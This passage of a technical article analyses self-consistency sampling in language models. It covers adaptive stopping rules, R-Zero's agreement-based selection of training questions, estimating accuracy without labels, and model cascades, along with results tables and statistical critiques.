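where I is the probability that a beta distribution with those two parameters gives to values below one half. P also equals the chance of getting at most v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is easy to check by hand. Aggarwal and colleagues stop when P exceeds 0.95. Three matching answers give 0.94 and a fourth raises this to 0.97, so four unanimous samples are enough. If one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

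Across three models and 17 datasets, the stopping rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than drawing a fixed number, usually 40, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 10 samples per question on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22 because its answers varied more.

For programs, Aggarwal and colleagues compute P separately for each test input and stop sampling when the geometric mean exceeds the threshold. This can happen even when the samples are nearly split on one input. For example, if P is 0.99 on 19 inputs and 0.6 on the twentieth, the mean is 0.966 and sampling stops. The twentieth input might be the edge case that separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

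Checking after every sample also gives the rule repeated chances to stop by luck. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its first four samples match one time in eight, and the rule then declares a majority that does not exist. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that avoids this problem. The user names an answer before sampling and sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever wrongly certifying it as the model's most likely answer. The test certifies the answer only when it is far enough ahead of the runner-up and clearly more probable than any answer not yet seen. The limit holds no matter when the user stops sampling.

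This protection requires many more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* examines a similar rule and finds that it cannot stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, so it saves no samples for a user who would have drawn only 40. Other successors handle questions with no clear winner differently. *BARS* (2026) sets a budget and can decline to answer, unlike an earlier certificate that returns the leading answer when the samples run out. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes BlendASC, which shares one budget among many questions and gives more samples to the uncertain ones.

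None of these rules tests whether the leading answer is right. Model C gives 480 to the round-table question with probability 0.90, so its first four samples are all 480 about 66% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency then stops with P = 0.97, which is the probability that 480 is the model's most common answer, not that it is correct. Ota and colleagues call their guarantee "distinct from answer correctness". Still, stopping early does little harm here, because 480 would almost certainly also be the most common answer among 40 samples.

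That reassurance applies only to independent samples. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) asked models for a provisional answer at intervals during a single chain of reasoning, and simulated stopping when three confident answers in a row agreed. Stopping there gave the correct answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the reasoning ran to the end. The early answers agreed because the model had not yet reached the step that would change them.

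### Choosing problems for training

A model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use agreement to find problems between these extremes without any human-written questions or answers. They make two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. If s is the majority share, the Challenger's reward is

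1 − 2|s − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is 1 when half of the answers match the majority, 0.6 when seven of ten do, and 0 when all ten do.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and Huang and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the majority answer. The majority answer becomes the label, and each new answer from the Solver gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The Solver would learn nothing from a question it always answers the same way, because training subtracts the question's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are equal.

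The formula uses the majority share as if it were the success rate, so a question that the Solver gets right half the time earns the same reward as one on which half of its samples share a mistake. In the second case, training rewards the Solver for repeating the mistake.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by treating GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions per round as correct. In a separate check, they used labels from Gemini. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base and its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

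| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The questions also became harder, which explains part of the decline. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round ones. The filter also makes some wrong labels inevitable. Even if the majority share were perfectly calibrated, labels with shares of 0.3 to 0.7 would be right only 30% to 70% of the time.

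The Solver improved for three rounds, even though by Gemini's count about half of the third-round labels were wrong. Wrong labels may not be the main cause of the later decline, since a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may reduce the variety of a model's outputs or amplify its biases.

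The filter seems useful, since the average score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7 without it. It removes easy questions and ambiguous ones, on which answers scatter. It also removes questions on which the Solver is unanimously wrong, which keeps the Solver from training on wrong labels but discards problems it could have learned from. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards questions on which several solvers disagree, which could keep some of these problems if the solvers make different mistakes.

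### Scoring a model on unlabelled problems

Suppose an evaluator averages the estimated chance of success over 1,000 problems with no answer key. Random errors in the estimates largely cancel, and their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, but adding problems does not remove errors in a consistent direction. If the model is unanimously wrong on 100 of the problems and the evaluator counts unanimity as success, those problems raise the score by 10 percentage points. They would raise it by the same amount in a set of 10,000 problems of the same kind, because 1,000 of those would be unanimously wrong.

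As with the ranking by incoherence, the estimates can still rank the models correctly if the bias is the same for every model. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60. If both estimates are 0.15 too high, they are 0.85 and 0.75, and the order is right. If the first estimate is 0.10 too high and the second is 0.25 too high, they are 0.80 and 0.85, and the order is wrong.

*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an absolute score can be estimated from unlabelled data. The tests mainly used Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, with signals from the probabilities behind one response instead of agreement among several. The table shows the average difference between the estimated and true scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

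| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.287 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 0.192 |
| Known score on labelled data from the same source | 0.035 |
| Regression from uncertainty to accuracy, fitted on labelled sets | 0.034 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the large errors in the first row to overconfidence, but overconfidence cannot explain the error on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The true score there was 0.944 and the average error was 0.677. An estimate between 0 and 1 can miss by that much only by being too low.

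Hu and colleagues recommend the regression, which had the lowest error. It beat reusing a known score by only about 0.001, so the uncertainty signals added almost nothing when labelled data from the same source was available. The signals should matter more on a new kind of problem, but the methods were less reliable in that setting. When they were fitted on commonsense questions and tested on judging summaries, even the best method had an error of 0.249. They lost little accuracy when moved between two sets of product and film reviews.

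Labelling a small part of the new set is often a better use of effort. With 200 randomly chosen problems, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.035, whatever mistakes the model makes. Using a language model to label them brings back the bias. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* found that a model asked once whether each answer was right approved 38% to 94% of the wrong ones.

### The same mistake in each decision

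Model C's confident but wrong answer of 480 does the least harm when the estimate is used to decide when to stop sampling, because a larger vote would have given the user 480 anyway.

R-Zero's filter would usually keep the question out of training, because at least eight samples would give 480 in about 93% of sets of ten. A less confident mistake is more dangerous for R-Zero. If 480 had a probability of 0.6, the question would pass the filter about four times in five, and training would then reward the Solver for answering 480.

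In an evaluation of a thousand questions, one question on which a model's samples agree on a wrong answer hardly matters. Many such questions inflate the estimated score, and they distort a ranking to the extent that some models have more of them than others.

A cascade decides each question separately, so a mistake on one is not averaged out over others. Nine matching answers out of ten put the question in the top row of the invented example, so the user receives 480. If the stronger model would have given the correct answer, 72, the user has saved $0.05 and lost $1. Better calibration would lower the accuracy assigned to that row, but it could not distinguish this question from the others in the row. To catch the error, the user would have to send the whole row to the stronger model or find another signal that separates the questions.
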